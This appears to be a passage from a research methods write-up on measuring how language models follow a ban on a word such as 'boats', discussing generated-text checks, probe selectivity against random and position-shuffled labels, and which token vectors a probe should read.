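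Generated text is needed as well, because a model may obey by never starting a sentence that could end in "boats", which the fixed slot can't detect. Generated text can also contain related subjects, as in the stories that Holtzman and West collected. But counting violations may miss a weakening prohibition. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models obeyed bans on particular words or on commas at or near 100% of the time while they worked on another task, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with an instruction to end with a certain phrase dropped by 50%. If the banned words were unlikely to begin with, the ban on them could have lost several bits of its effect without lowering compliance.

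A probe's high score may reflect the probe more than the model, because a flexible classifier can learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore also train the probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points.

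*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this test's assumption that the vectors can't contain information about random labels. If each word always has the same random label, information about which word it is will help a probe find the label. The paper gave each distinct word a random part of speech, and its probe learned these labels with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure, the probe was the least selective of those tested, although another test had suggested the opposite.

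Filler also creates a risk that a probe will respond to a token's position instead of the prohibition. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling the real labels among vectors at the same position. A real probe has to do better than one trained on the shuffled labels, and information about position can't help it do so. In our design, we shuffle the labels "mentioned" and "forbidden" among prompts of the same length. Both kinds of prompt contain "boats", so detecting the word can't help either.

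The result also depends on which vectors the probe reads. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, the largest difference between the forbidden and absent prompts was 0.278 when the probe read the last token, but 0.632 when it read an average over all tokens. Such an average would be misleading as the filler grows. "Boats" might be one of 22 tokens without filler and one of 1,046 with the longest filler, so the average could change greatly even if the vector at "boats" stayed the same. Reading the vector at the slot avoids this problem.

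Because of the limits described earlier, attention weights can help explain a change in the forbidden word's probability but can't replace measuring it. Rana likewise recommends monitoring the word's probability with and without the prohibition, rather than monitoring attention.
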